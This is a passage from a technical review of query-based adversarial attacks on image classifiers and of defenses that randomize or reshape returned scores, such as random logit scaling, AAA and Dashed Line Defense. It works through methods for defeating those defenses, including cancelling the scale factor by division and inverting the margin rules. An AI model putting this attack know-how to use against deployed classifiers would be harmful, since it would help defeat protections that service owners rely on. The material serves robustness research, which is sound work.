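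Label-only attacks vary even more in strength. On Chen and Gu's first network, RayS reduced accuracy to 54.0 percent, while HopSkipJump left it at 76.8 percent and Sign-OPT at 85.1 percent. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT were designed mainly for L2 budgets, which puts them at a disadvantage here. On this network, access to scores appears to lower accuracy by a further 26 percentage points if the label-only baseline is HopSkipJump, but by 3 if it is RayS.

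Dong and colleagues also measured the smallest L∞ perturbation that fooled each network. To three decimals, the median was 0.002 for the undefended network and 0.030 for the adversarially trained one under both the gradient attack and NATTACK. The undefended network was a smaller model, ResNet-56, so its architecture may account for part of the fifteenfold difference.

### Networks on which labels beat scores

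Chen and Gu also tested three newer variants of adversarial training whose inventors had reported better robustness. The two gradient attacks in the table ran for 100 steps each, one on cross-entropy and one on the margin.

| Variant | No attack | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, margin | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
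| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels, beat every other attack by at least 10 points. Under RayS, all three variants were less robust than the two older networks they were supposed to improve on. The gradient attacks had overestimated the variants' robustness, and a label-only attack beating gradient attacks is the usual sign of a poor test.

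The Square Attack also failed. Classifiers' accuracy under it is within half a percentage point of their accuracy under the gradient attack on the margin, and both attacks use the margin to measure progress. Chen and Gu suspect that loss functions such as the margin and cross-entropy are poor guides for attacking these networks. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class the same probability for two altered images, but nearly all the remaining probability goes to a single rival class for the first image and is spread over nine for the second. The first image is closer to an error, but cross-entropy is the same for both. Chen and Gu say that similar examples exist for the margin, which can be small even where no small change to the image leads to an error. RayS avoids the problem because it compares distances to the decision boundary.

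The experiment shows that a score can mislead an attack even when nobody has added noise to the network's output or otherwise altered it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because a single attack can be so misleading, most researchers now test robust networks with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

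1. Projected gradient descent on cross-entropy, in a version that chooses its own step size.
2. The same method aimed at particular wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation did, changes nothing.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest point across the decision boundary.
4. The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

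Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each defense, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

The Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that needs no gradients, and it is included to catch networks that mask them. When a network doesn't mask its gradients, the Square Attack adds little to the other three. The closest measurement comes from Uesato and colleagues' control experiment, in which SPSA added 0.2 percent of images to those a gradient attack had already fooled the network on. Used alone on Chen and Gu's two older networks, the Square Attack left accuracy 2.1 and 0.8 points higher than the best gradient attack did, even with eight times as many queries as AutoAttack allows it.

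### A ResNet-50 on ImageNet

Scores look much less powerful when queries are scarce. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested networks from RobustBench on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They count an attack as successful if it changes the network's answer. These are their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

| Attack | Access | Answers changed | Answers unchanged | Share of the ceiling |
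|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.84% | 56.16% | 100% |
| Square Attack | Scores, 1,000 queries | 16.05% | 83.95% | 37% |
| SignFlip | Labels, 1,000 queries | 4.29% | 95.71% | 10% |
| LGV | No queries | 2.92% | 97.08% | 7% |

LGV, the most successful transfer attack on this network, makes its images using a collection of variants of one local model. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90 percent of images. Its success rate was lower on this network partly because fewer images are vulnerable, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. If LGV had still succeeded on 90 percent of the vulnerable images, it would have changed about 39 percent of the network's answers.

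Results on the other networks were similar. Across seven adversarially trained networks, the score-based Square Attack reached between 32 and 41 percent of AutoAttack's success rate, and the label-only SignFlip reached between 5 and 10 percent. The Square Attack therefore succeeded roughly four to seven times as often as SignFlip. That ratio probably overstates the advantage of having scores, because Djilani and colleagues didn't run RayS, another label-only attack, and the CIFAR-10 results show that the ratio depends heavily on which label-only attack is used.

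At a budget of 1,000 queries, an attacker who correctly guesses that a classifier was adversarially trained can do about as well without its scores. Djilani and colleagues tested Swin-L, a large transformer from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) that was among the strongest networks in their study. AutoAttack changed 25.98 percent of its answers, and the Square Attack changed 8.65 percent with 1,000 queries. A simple transfer attack, a gradient attack with momentum, changed only 0.51 percent when built on an ordinary network, but 8.94 percent when built on an adversarially trained one.

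BASES worked better still by combining the two sources of information. It attacks several local models at once and uses the target's scores to set the weight of each. With ordinary local models, it changed 1.26 percent of Swin-L's answers. Adding robust models raised this to 12.55 percent, almost half the ceiling. However, one of the added models was a smaller version of Swin-L with the same kind of training, and few attackers could count on having such a close match.

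Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *BlackboxBench* for why the local model matters. They measured which spatial frequencies, from broad gradations to fine texture, influence a network's answer. Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on frequencies that ordinary networks all disregard, notably the very lowest. A perturbation made on one kind of network therefore changes frequencies that the other kind largely ignores, which weakens attacks in both directions. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the attack with momentum succeeded on 51.62 percent of images when built on an ordinary network and on 15.96 percent when built on an adversarially trained one.

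A classifier can resist AutoAttack better than another classifier does and still be more vulnerable to a weaker attack. One network in Djilani and colleagues' study combined a robust model with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on normal images. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.48 percent of images, slightly less often than against Swin-L. But BASES with ordinary local models succeeded on 4.77 percent, nearly four times its rate against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attribute the higher BASES rate to the ordinary model in the combination.

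### Robustness or too few queries?

If the gradient attack finds an adversarial example for an image and the score-based attack does not, the network is still not robust on that image. The gap between the two attacks' success rates measures how hard such examples are to find without the weights. The score-based attack may fall short because it ran out of queries or because its search got stuck. Plotting accuracy against the number of queries helps to tell these causes apart. If accuracy is still falling at the query limit, a shortage of queries is the likelier cause.

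On CIFAR-10, the classifiers' accuracy under RayS stopped falling after about 10,000 iterations, a quarter of the limit. RayS needs 7,167 flips to flip every block once, from the whole image down to single pixel values. After that, it can only retry single values, and Chen and Gu prove that it eventually reaches a direction that no single flip improves. A better direction may exist, but finding it would require flipping several values together. The last few percentage points between RayS and the gradient attacks are therefore due to a limit of the algorithm, and more queries would not have closed the gap.

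A shortage of queries is the more likely cause in the ImageNet tests. The images contain 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks had a fortieth of the queries that Chen and Gu allowed. After 1,000 flips, a search like RayS's would still be changing blocks of about 300 values. The Square Attack normally runs for 10,000 queries, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 94 percent of the ceiling with 40,000 queries.

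Djilani and colleagues tried larger query budgets and describe the effect as negligible, but their tests don't settle the matter for the Square Attack because they never raised its query limit without also raising the perturbation budget. They also report the same 79 percent success rate for this attack on an undefended network and in a test with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so neither figure is a safe baseline. When they gave BASES four times the computation, the extra steps went into the local models, and the target received no additional queries. Success on the ResNet-50 stayed below 3 percent.

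The most informative test used TREMBA, which learns a compact set of perturbation patterns from ordinary local models and then searches among them using the target's scores. Quadrupling the number of search steps raised its success rate against the ResNet-50 from 3.56 to 5.24 percent. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the number of steps raised it from 32.67 to 37.79 percent. These gains are hard to call negligible, but they also suggest that patterns learned from ordinary networks work poorly against a robust target.

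In a benchmark with a larger set of attacks, Zheng and colleagues compared an undefended ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained networks of similar design. Success rates were considerably lower on the adversarially trained networks, but successful attacks took about as many queries on average as on the undefended one. This is consistent with adversarial training removing the adversarial examples for some images and leaving those for others about as easy to find. A low query limit could also produce this pattern, because the average excludes attacks that would have succeeded only with more queries than the limit allowed.

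Zheng and colleagues' success rates are hard to compare with Djilani and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues report that RayS succeeded on more than 70 percent of images against every defense they tested. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on at most 51 percent of images against any robust network in *RobustBlack*, so Zheng and colleagues must have used a larger budget or weaker networks. They also describe the attacks as targeted, although RayS never reached the chosen class in Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet test.

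The missing experiment would compare the Square Attack with a recent label-only attack on the same robust ImageNet networks, at 4/255, with query limits rising from 1,000 to perhaps 100,000. If both attacks approached AutoAttack's result, scores would mainly save queries, as they do on CIFAR-10. If the label-only attack stopped improving well short of that result, hiding the scores would protect some images even from an attacker who could make many more queries.

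## Defenses that randomize the returned scores

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An owner can defend against score-based attacks with less computing by keeping the trained classifier and randomly varying its scores from one query to the next. The variation rarely changes the label of an ordinary image, but it can hide the small score differences that guide the attacker. Most of the adversarial examples remain, so the defense works only as long as the attacker can't find them.

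### How noise misleads an attacker

Suppose a cat picture has a margin of 1.50 and a small change lowers it to 1.48. An attacker who sees exact scores keeps the change. Now suppose the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the margin on every query. The true difference is still −0.02, but the difference between two readings now has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The margin therefore appears to rise 44 percent of the time, and the attacker does little better than guessing.

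An attacker can recover the difference between two images' scores by sending each image k times and averaging its scores, which researchers call expectation over transformation. The error of the average falls as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

| Queries per image | Noise in the difference (standard deviation) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 33% |
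| 50 | 0.020 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 2% |

An attack can succeed even if it makes many wrong decisions, so it would usually need fewer than 200 queries per image. Large changes need no averaging. For example, if a change lowers the margin by 0.5, noise of this strength hides the improvement in only about 2 of 10,000 comparisons.

The Square Attack has an additional weakness because it compares each new margin with the lowest one so far. If noise makes one reading 0.2 too low, the attacker rejects real improvements until one falls below that reading.

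How often the noise misleads the attacker depends on how large it is relative to the score changes caused by the attacker's steps. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) treat the classifier as linear near the image and assume that the attacker tries Gaussian random steps. Under these assumptions, the attacker misjudges a step with probability arctan(r)/π, where r is the typical size of the noise in the score difference before and after the step, divided by the typical size of the true difference. This probability is 25 percent if the noise and the true difference are equally large, about 40 percent if the noise is three times as large, and never more than 50 percent.

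### Noise on inputs, logits and internal features

The owner can add the noise before, inside or after the network. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each incoming image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.6 to 93.6 percent for a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9 to 73.0 percent for an ImageNet network.

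This gave little protection against a well-prepared attacker. Qin and colleagues tuned the step size of each attack and let it average up to ten queries per image. The Square Attack then failed on 11.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images, up from 2 percent without the defense, and on 10.1 percent of ImageNet images, up from none. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) ran the attack without averaging and with 2,500 queries. Noise of the same strength raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 1.6 to 53.3 percent. The networks and query limits differ, but the contrast suggests that tests with a standard attack greatly overestimate the protection this defense gives.

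Qin and colleagues also proved that an upper limit on the chance of a wrong decision rises with the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. Fu and colleagues object that an upper limit is weak evidence of protection, because a defender needs to know the minimum harm that the noise does to an attack.

Stronger noise helps more if the network can tolerate it, and adversarially trained networks tolerate it fairly well. For one such network on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.05 raised accuracy under the Square Attack from 49.9 to 73.0 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.5 to 87.4 percent.

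Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score when the classifier's top confidence is below a threshold θ. They call these scores logits, but they are softmax probabilities. Ordinary images rarely fall below the threshold, but an attack usually has to pass through a region of low confidence to reach another class. With θ at 0.3, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. The success rate of a targeted NES attack fell from 100 to 8 percent.

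The defense did less well when any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker. The Square Attack still succeeded on 38 percent of ImageNet images, and SimBA, another random-search attack, on 96 percent. The threshold may be part of the reason. If two classes share nearly all the probability, the higher one always has at least about half, so an attacker can cross the boundary between them without triggering the noise. Raising θ to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely but only reduced the Square Attack's success rate to 30 percent. Aithal and Li tried larger query budgets and different step sizes as countermeasures to the defense, but they did not try averaging.

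Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the activations of a hidden layer and compared this with adding noise to the input, at settings that reduced ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. On CIFAR-10, both defenses lowered the ordinary accuracy of a VGG-19 network from 96.3 to 94.9 percent. After 10,000 queries of the Square Attack, the network still classified 58.4 percent of images correctly with activation noise and 27.1 percent with input noise. The advantage was much smaller on other networks. A ResNet-50, for example, classified 52.8 percent correctly with activation noise and 48.8 percent with input noise.

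Averaging repeated queries also weakened the defense. When the attacker averaged ten queries for each altered image, within the same total of 10,000, the VGG-19's accuracy fell to 23.1 percent with feature noise and to 3.2 percent with input noise. The attacker could try only a tenth as many changes but judged each one more accurately, so the attack did far more damage.

Averaging doesn't help every attack. In Qin and colleagues' ImageNet test with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten queries cut the Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3 to 17.1 percent but raised that of NES from 76.2 to 78.1 percent. NES uses many queries for each step, so averaging left it too few steps within the limit.

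When a defense adds noise to the input, the average score over repeated queries converges to a smoothed score, the mean over many slightly different images, and not to the original score. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect on their defense. But the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier, and the smoothed scores are a reasonable guide to the label it returns most often.

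### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid the loss of accuracy by multiplying all the logits by one random number:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b for every query

Since m is positive, the classes keep their order, so the label never changes. In the cat example, the defense might return the margin of 1.5 as 0.9 on one query (m = 0.6) and as 12 on the next (m = 8).

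Because the noise is proportional to the margin, larger steps help the attacker less than they would against noise of a fixed size. Suppose m lies between 0.5 and 10, and a change lowers the true margin from 1.5 to 1.4. The attacker sees the returned margin rise 46 percent of the time. Even if the change halves the true margin, the returned margin rises 22 percent of the time.

False records are also a serious problem here, because a very small m produces a very low margin that later queries are unlikely to beat. If the comparisons depended on m alone, the Square Attack would set a new record only about ten times in 10,000 queries.

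The experiments assume an attacker who knows the defense but not the values of m. These are the success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

| Defense | Change in accuracy | Square Attack | SignHunter | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −3.4 points | 79.0% | 60.3% | 88.4% | 54.9% |
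| Logit noise | −0.4 points | 66.2% | 43.1% | 87.4% | 51.1% |
| Feature noise | −0.6 points | 70.9% | 45.1% | 84.9% | 57.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 18.8% | 79.4% | 25.7% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 17.9% | 73.0% | 1.6% |

Random scaling did better than the noise defenses against all four attacks, without reducing accuracy. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 100 percent to 59.6 percent with the narrow range and 48.5 percent with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues describe the logit noise as Aithal and Li's defense, but don't mention that defense's threshold.

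The exact figures in the table, which come from 1,000 images, are uncertain. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran the Square Attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it succeeded on 69.3 percent with the narrow range and 53.0 percent with the wide one. Both rates are about ten points higher than the table's, a far larger gap than a random sample of 1,000 should produce. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the narrow-range test with only 1,000 queries in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. The attack succeeded on 47.3 percent of images with random scaling, 64.1 percent with logit noise and 80.5 percent with input noise of 0.01, so the defenses ranked in the same order as before. One of the four researchers on that paper had also worked on random scaling.

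Raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the Square Attack's success rate against the wide range only from 44.5 to 46.2 percent. Dashtbani and colleagues take the small increases in this test as a sign of genuine robustness, but a search stuck on a false record would also gain little from more queries. Scaling doesn't change any labels, so the defended classifier has the same adversarial examples as the undefended one.

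### Averaging out the factor

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages the scores from k queries at each step. They allowed the Square Attack 1,000 steps for each value of k, so the attacker with k = 10 could make ten times as many queries as the one with k = 1.

| Defense | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |
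| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

In a separate test with k = 100, the attack succeeded on 74.1 percent of images with the narrow range and 73.2 percent with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argue that these queries add to the attacker's work and make the attack easier to detect.

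An attacker who averages logits needs roughly 460 queries per image with the narrow range, and 560 with the wide one, to tell a margin of 1.5 from one of 1.4 with about 98 percent reliability. The numbers are close because the standard deviation of m is a little over half its mean in both cases. The wide range should therefore add little protection, yet at k = 10 it held the attack's success rate to 42.5 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the narrow range. A likely explanation is that the attack averaged probabilities, which saturate when m is large. The paper is ambiguous about which was averaged, since its threat model has the service return scaled logits while most of its analysis concerns probabilities.

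### What scaling does to the confidence values

A well-calibrated classifier is right on 80 percent of the images it classifies with 80 percent confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 2.7 percent for the undefended ResNet-18. Random scaling raised it to 4.0 percent with the narrow range and 4.5 percent with the wide one, while logit noise and feature noise left it almost unchanged.

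The calibration error of 4.5 percent also implies that the wide range pushes almost every confidence value close to 1. The network is right on 95.5 percent of the test images, so if it gave a confidence of 100 percent every time, its calibration error would be exactly the 4.5 percent of images that it gets wrong. Javeri and colleagues independently suspect that random scaling turns some outputs into a single 1 and a row of 0s, which leaves the attacker almost no slope to follow.

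In the cat example, the 32-bit probability of the runner-up is 0 once m exceeds about 69. With the wide range, that happens on 93 percent of queries, and in those cases the attacker learns only the label. Ordinary customers lose the same information, so they can no longer tell an easy image from a doubtful one, which matters if they send doubtful images to a person for checking.

Dashtbani and colleagues report that scaling with the narrow range distorted the probabilities on CIFAR-10 less, on average, than the noise defenses. Javeri and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to an average of 0.33 with random scaling, 0.26 with logit noise and 0.11 with input noise of 0.01. Many networks are nearly certain about most CIFAR-10 images, which leaves less confidence information to distort.

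### Removing the factor by division

Averaging may be unnecessary, because every logit in a reply has the same factor. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits, in order, then

(m·z₁ − m·z₂) / (m·z₁ − m·z₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

and m disappears. An attacker who sees probabilities can compute the same ratio from their logarithms. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as the correct class is in first place, and it reaches 0 at the boundary with another class.

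Suppose a change to the cat picture lowers the logit of cat from 5.0 to 4.9 and leaves dog at 3.5 and fox at 1.0. These are some replies the attacker might get:

| Image | m | Returned logits | Apparent margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 3.0, 2.1, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Original | 8 | 40.0, 28.0, 8.0 | 12.0 | 0.375 |
| Changed | 2 | 9.8, 7.0, 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.359 |
| Changed | 9 | 44.1, 31.5, 9.0 | 12.6 | 0.359 |

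The apparent margins are useless for comparing the two images, but the ratio shows the improvement with one query per image. The attacker could run the Square Attack as usual and keep a square whenever the ratio falls.

This argument is derived from the defense's formula, not from experiments. The paper and its appendices test averaging with up to 100 queries per image, but they don't test any scale-independent measure. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed the ratio for gradient attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and AutoAttack uses a version of it. They found it about as effective as the margin on most networks and much more effective on a few.

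The ratio is an imperfect substitute for the margin because it also depends on the third class. If a change to the picture lowers the fox logit from 1.0 to −1.0 and leaves the cat and dog logits alone, the ratio falls from 0.375 to 0.25, although the picture is no closer to being misclassified. An attacker who sees many scores could instead divide the margin by the standard deviation of all the logits. The factor still cancels, and a change in one minor class has little effect.

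Division fails if the service returns fewer than three nonzero probabilities. If there are only two classes, or the service returns only the top two probabilities, the attacker can compute m(z₁ − z₂) but has no second difference to divide by. Rounding can also turn the third probability into 0.

Repeating queries can also overcome saturation. In the cat example, the third probability stays above zero in 32-bit arithmetic as long as m is below about 26, which is always true with the narrow range and true on about one query in 40 with the wide range. A reply with a nonzero third probability is usable, so the attacker can repeat the query until he gets one. Needing about 40 queries per comparison would slow him down, and images with wider gaps between the logits would take more. If the service returns scaled logits, as in the threat model, nothing saturates and every reply is usable with either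 range.

The protection that remains after division therefore comes from withholding the scores, through saturation or rounding, and the randomness adds little. An owner willing to lose the scores could get the same protection by returning only the label.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

Noise on the input or the features can change the label near a boundary, so it interferes with label-only attacks too. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy under SignFlip rose from 20.5 percent to 85.5 percent with input noise and 82.5 percent with feature noise. RayS was harder to stop, and they report that it did more damage than the score-based attacks even against classifiers with a noise defense. Aithal and Li's noise also affects the label, and with θ at 0.3 it reduced targeted HopSkipJump's success rate on ImageNet from 100 percent to 0.

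Random logit scaling does not protect against label-only attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues state, because it never changes the predicted label. They consider this acceptable because such attacks need thousands of queries. But RayS and DPAttack nearly always fooled an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 within the same perturbation budget, after a few hundred queries on average. Both would work equally well against random logit scaling, whereas the Square Attack, which relies on the scaled scores, succeeded on 48.5 percent of images with the wide range.

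## Defenses that reshape the returned scores by a fixed rule

When a defense changes the scores by a fixed rule, the same image always gets the same scores, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker. The rule keeps the label but produces a false margin, which often rises when the true margin falls. An attacker who keeps every change that lowers the returned margin then gets stuck or moves away from the decision boundary.

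### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed the first defense of this kind, AAA for short. AAA divides the possible logit margins into intervals of length τ, normally 6. The linear version turns each interval upside down. For a true margin L, it aims to return

D(L) = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Between 0 and 6, this is simply 6 − L. The sine version replaces the sudden jumps between intervals with a wave:

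D(L) = L + ατ · sin(2πL/τ)

with α = 0.7. These are some margins under the two rules:

| True margin | Returned by AAA-linear | Returned by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | −5.9 | −0.5 |

The returned margin always has the correct sign, so the label never changes. If an attacker starts at a true margin of 5.0 under the linear rule, every small step toward the boundary raises the returned margin, so he undoes those steps and keeps the ones that lead away from the boundary. Under the sine rule, he makes progress at first, but the returned margin reaches a low of 0.19 at a true margin of 4.3 and then rises until the true margin is down to 1.7. To get a returned margin below 0.19, he would have to jump almost all the way to the boundary in a single step.

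AAA leaves the network itself unchanged. For each reply, it adjusts the logits over 100 small optimization steps to minimize

| returned margin − D(L) | + 5 · | returned confidence − calibrated confidence |

where the calibrated confidence comes from dividing the original logits by a fixed temperature. The adjustment added about 0.15 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

AAA-linear worked very well against the ordinary Square Attack. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, the attack cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.8 to 0.1 percent. Under the same attack, the network had 80.6 percent accuracy with AAA-linear, and an adversarially trained network had 67.4 percent. Accuracy with AAA-linear had already fallen to 81.4 percent after 100 queries, so the other 2,400 lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points.

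QueryNet, an attack that also trains substitute models on the replies, lowered accuracy more, to 49.6 percent. The altered scores evidently still contained enough information, at least in the labels, to train a useful substitute.

### Changing direction when the search stalls

An attacker who notices that lowering the returned margin doesn't work can try raising it. Chen and colleagues tested this themselves, with 100 queries per image. An attack that always tried to raise the margin cut accuracy with AAA-linear from 81.4 to 57.3 percent, and one that tried both directions cut it to 62.9 percent. With AAA-sine, accuracy stayed above 76 percent in both tests, and they concluded that it could withstand adaptive attackers too.

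But an attacker can switch between lowering and raising the returned margin whenever the search stalls, an idea two teams had independently. In Fu and colleagues' version, the attacker starts by lowering it and switches after every 23 consecutive failed attempts. Against AAA-sine, an attacker who starts at a true margin of 5.0 can reach 4.3 by lowering the returned margin, then 1.7 by raising it, then the boundary by lowering it again. At 4.3, however, the returned margin rises whether the true margin increases or decreases, so the attacker may move away from the boundary instead.

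Fu and colleagues tried this on RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. When the attacker changed direction, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7 to 41.5 percent with AAA-sine and from 79.9 to 17.5 percent with AAA-linear, which had previously looked much stronger.

Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 defended by AAA-sine, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.8 percent of images. Switching after five failed attempts raised this to 74.9 percent, and switching after ten raised it to 81.4 percent. With switching, successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

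The same paper shows that testing with more queries can mislead. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the ordinary Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine only from 44.0 to 46.2 percent. Dashtbani and colleagues had interpreted an equally flat curve for random logit scaling as genuine robustness. With AAA-sine, the curve was flat because the search had stalled, and a small change to the attack restarted it.

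### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to stop attackers who change direction. It also works in intervals of length τ = 6, but it cuts each interval into narrow bands and alternates between two rules. If u is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the defense returns the bottom of the interval plus

- hτ + (1 − h)u in the upper bands, or
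- hτ − hu in the lower bands.

With h = 0.3, these are 1.8 + 0.7u and 1.8 − 0.3u. In the main experiments each band is 0.12 wide, so a tiny change to the image can move the margin from one rule to the other:

| True margin | Rule | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Upper | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | Lower | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | Upper | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | Upper | 2.50 |

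An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5.1 to 5.0 sees the returned margin fall sharply to 0.30 and keeps the change. He is then stuck, because every smaller true margin in the interval returns more than 0.30. If he switches to raising the returned margin, he accepts a true margin of 4.9, which returns 5.23, but he is stuck again because every smaller true margin in the interval returns less than that.

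Fu and colleagues proved a limit on the ordinary attack for a variant that picks between the two rules at random. If the true margin starts at τ or more and no step can change it by more than ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance of the upper rule. With p = ½ and steps of at most 1, that is 1 in 32. With steps of up to 3, it is only 1 in 2, and the Square Attack's first squares can be large. For an attacker who changes direction, they proved only a minimum number of reversals. With steps of at most 1, this is two on average, which would cost about 46 failed attempts.

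In the experiments, the defense did much better than that minimum suggests. The table gives RegNet-Y's accuracy under four versions of the Square Attack:

| Version of the attack | No defense | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 76.4% |
| Change direction when stalled | 6.9% | 77.7% |
| Accept half of the worse steps | 32.4% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues present the last row as the defense's worst case. Simulated annealing accepts many bad steps early on and fewer later, which can free a search that is stuck. But the attack itself is poor, since the undefended network kept 61.5 percent accuracy under it. With the published settings, the probability of accepting a step that raises the margin by 1 starts at 96 percent and takes more than 1,000 queries to fall to 37 percent, so the search wanders for much of its budget with or without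 a defense. On the other two networks, the defense also raised accuracy under simulated annealing by only about three points.

### Recovering the true margin

An attacker who knows the rule may not need to search through the false margins at all. In Dashed Line Defense, the lower rule always returns a value less than 1.8 above the bottom of the interval, and the upper rule always returns a value more than 1.8 above it. The returned margin therefore reveals which rule produced it, and the attacker can solve for u:

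- If the returned margin is r above a multiple of 6 and r is less than 1.8, then u = (1.8 − r)/0.3.
- If r is greater than 1.8, then u = (r − 1.8)/0.7.

A returned margin of 0.30 gives u = 5.0, and 5.23 gives u = 4.9, as in the table. The attacker can run the ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins with one query per image, as if there were no defense.

This follows from the published formulas, but none of the four attacks in the paper uses it. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which rule applies. They reject the random variant because of a similar attack, in which the attacker repeats a query until he has seen both possible values. The repetition is unnecessary, since a single value is enough in either variant.

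Even if the owner kept τ and h secret, an attacker could probably work them out by fading one image into another and plotting the returned margins, which would fall on two sets of straight lines with different slopes. The attacker would have to do this only once for the whole service.

The AAA-linear rule is its own inverse, so applying it to a returned margin of 1.0 recovers the true margin of 5.0. AAA-sine is harder to undo because up to three true margins share the same returned value. For example, a returned margin of 3.0 could come from a true margin of 0.6, 3.0 or 5.4. AAA's calibration term also shifts the returned margin away from the formula's value, so the recovered margin would be approximate for both versions.

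An attacker can also get around Dashed Line Defense by using the other classes' scores, because the defense changes only the top class's score. Someone who reads logits sees the other scores exactly, and someone who reads probabilities can take their logarithms to get the exact differences between the other classes' logits. In a targeted attack, the attacker could use these to raise the target class to second place without interference from the defense, which would hide only how far the target is from the top class. Fu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks guided by the margin, so they didn't measure how much the other scores help.

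### Gradient Confusion

In Gradient Confusion, by Javeri and colleagues, the returned scores also depend on the Jacobian J, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each pixel value, so there is no fixed curve that an attacker could invert. The owner can compute J from the weights, but the attacker can't.

Let f be the true margin between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the margin the defense returns. The defense looks for returned probabilities p̃ that make the slopes of the two margins disagree as much as possible:

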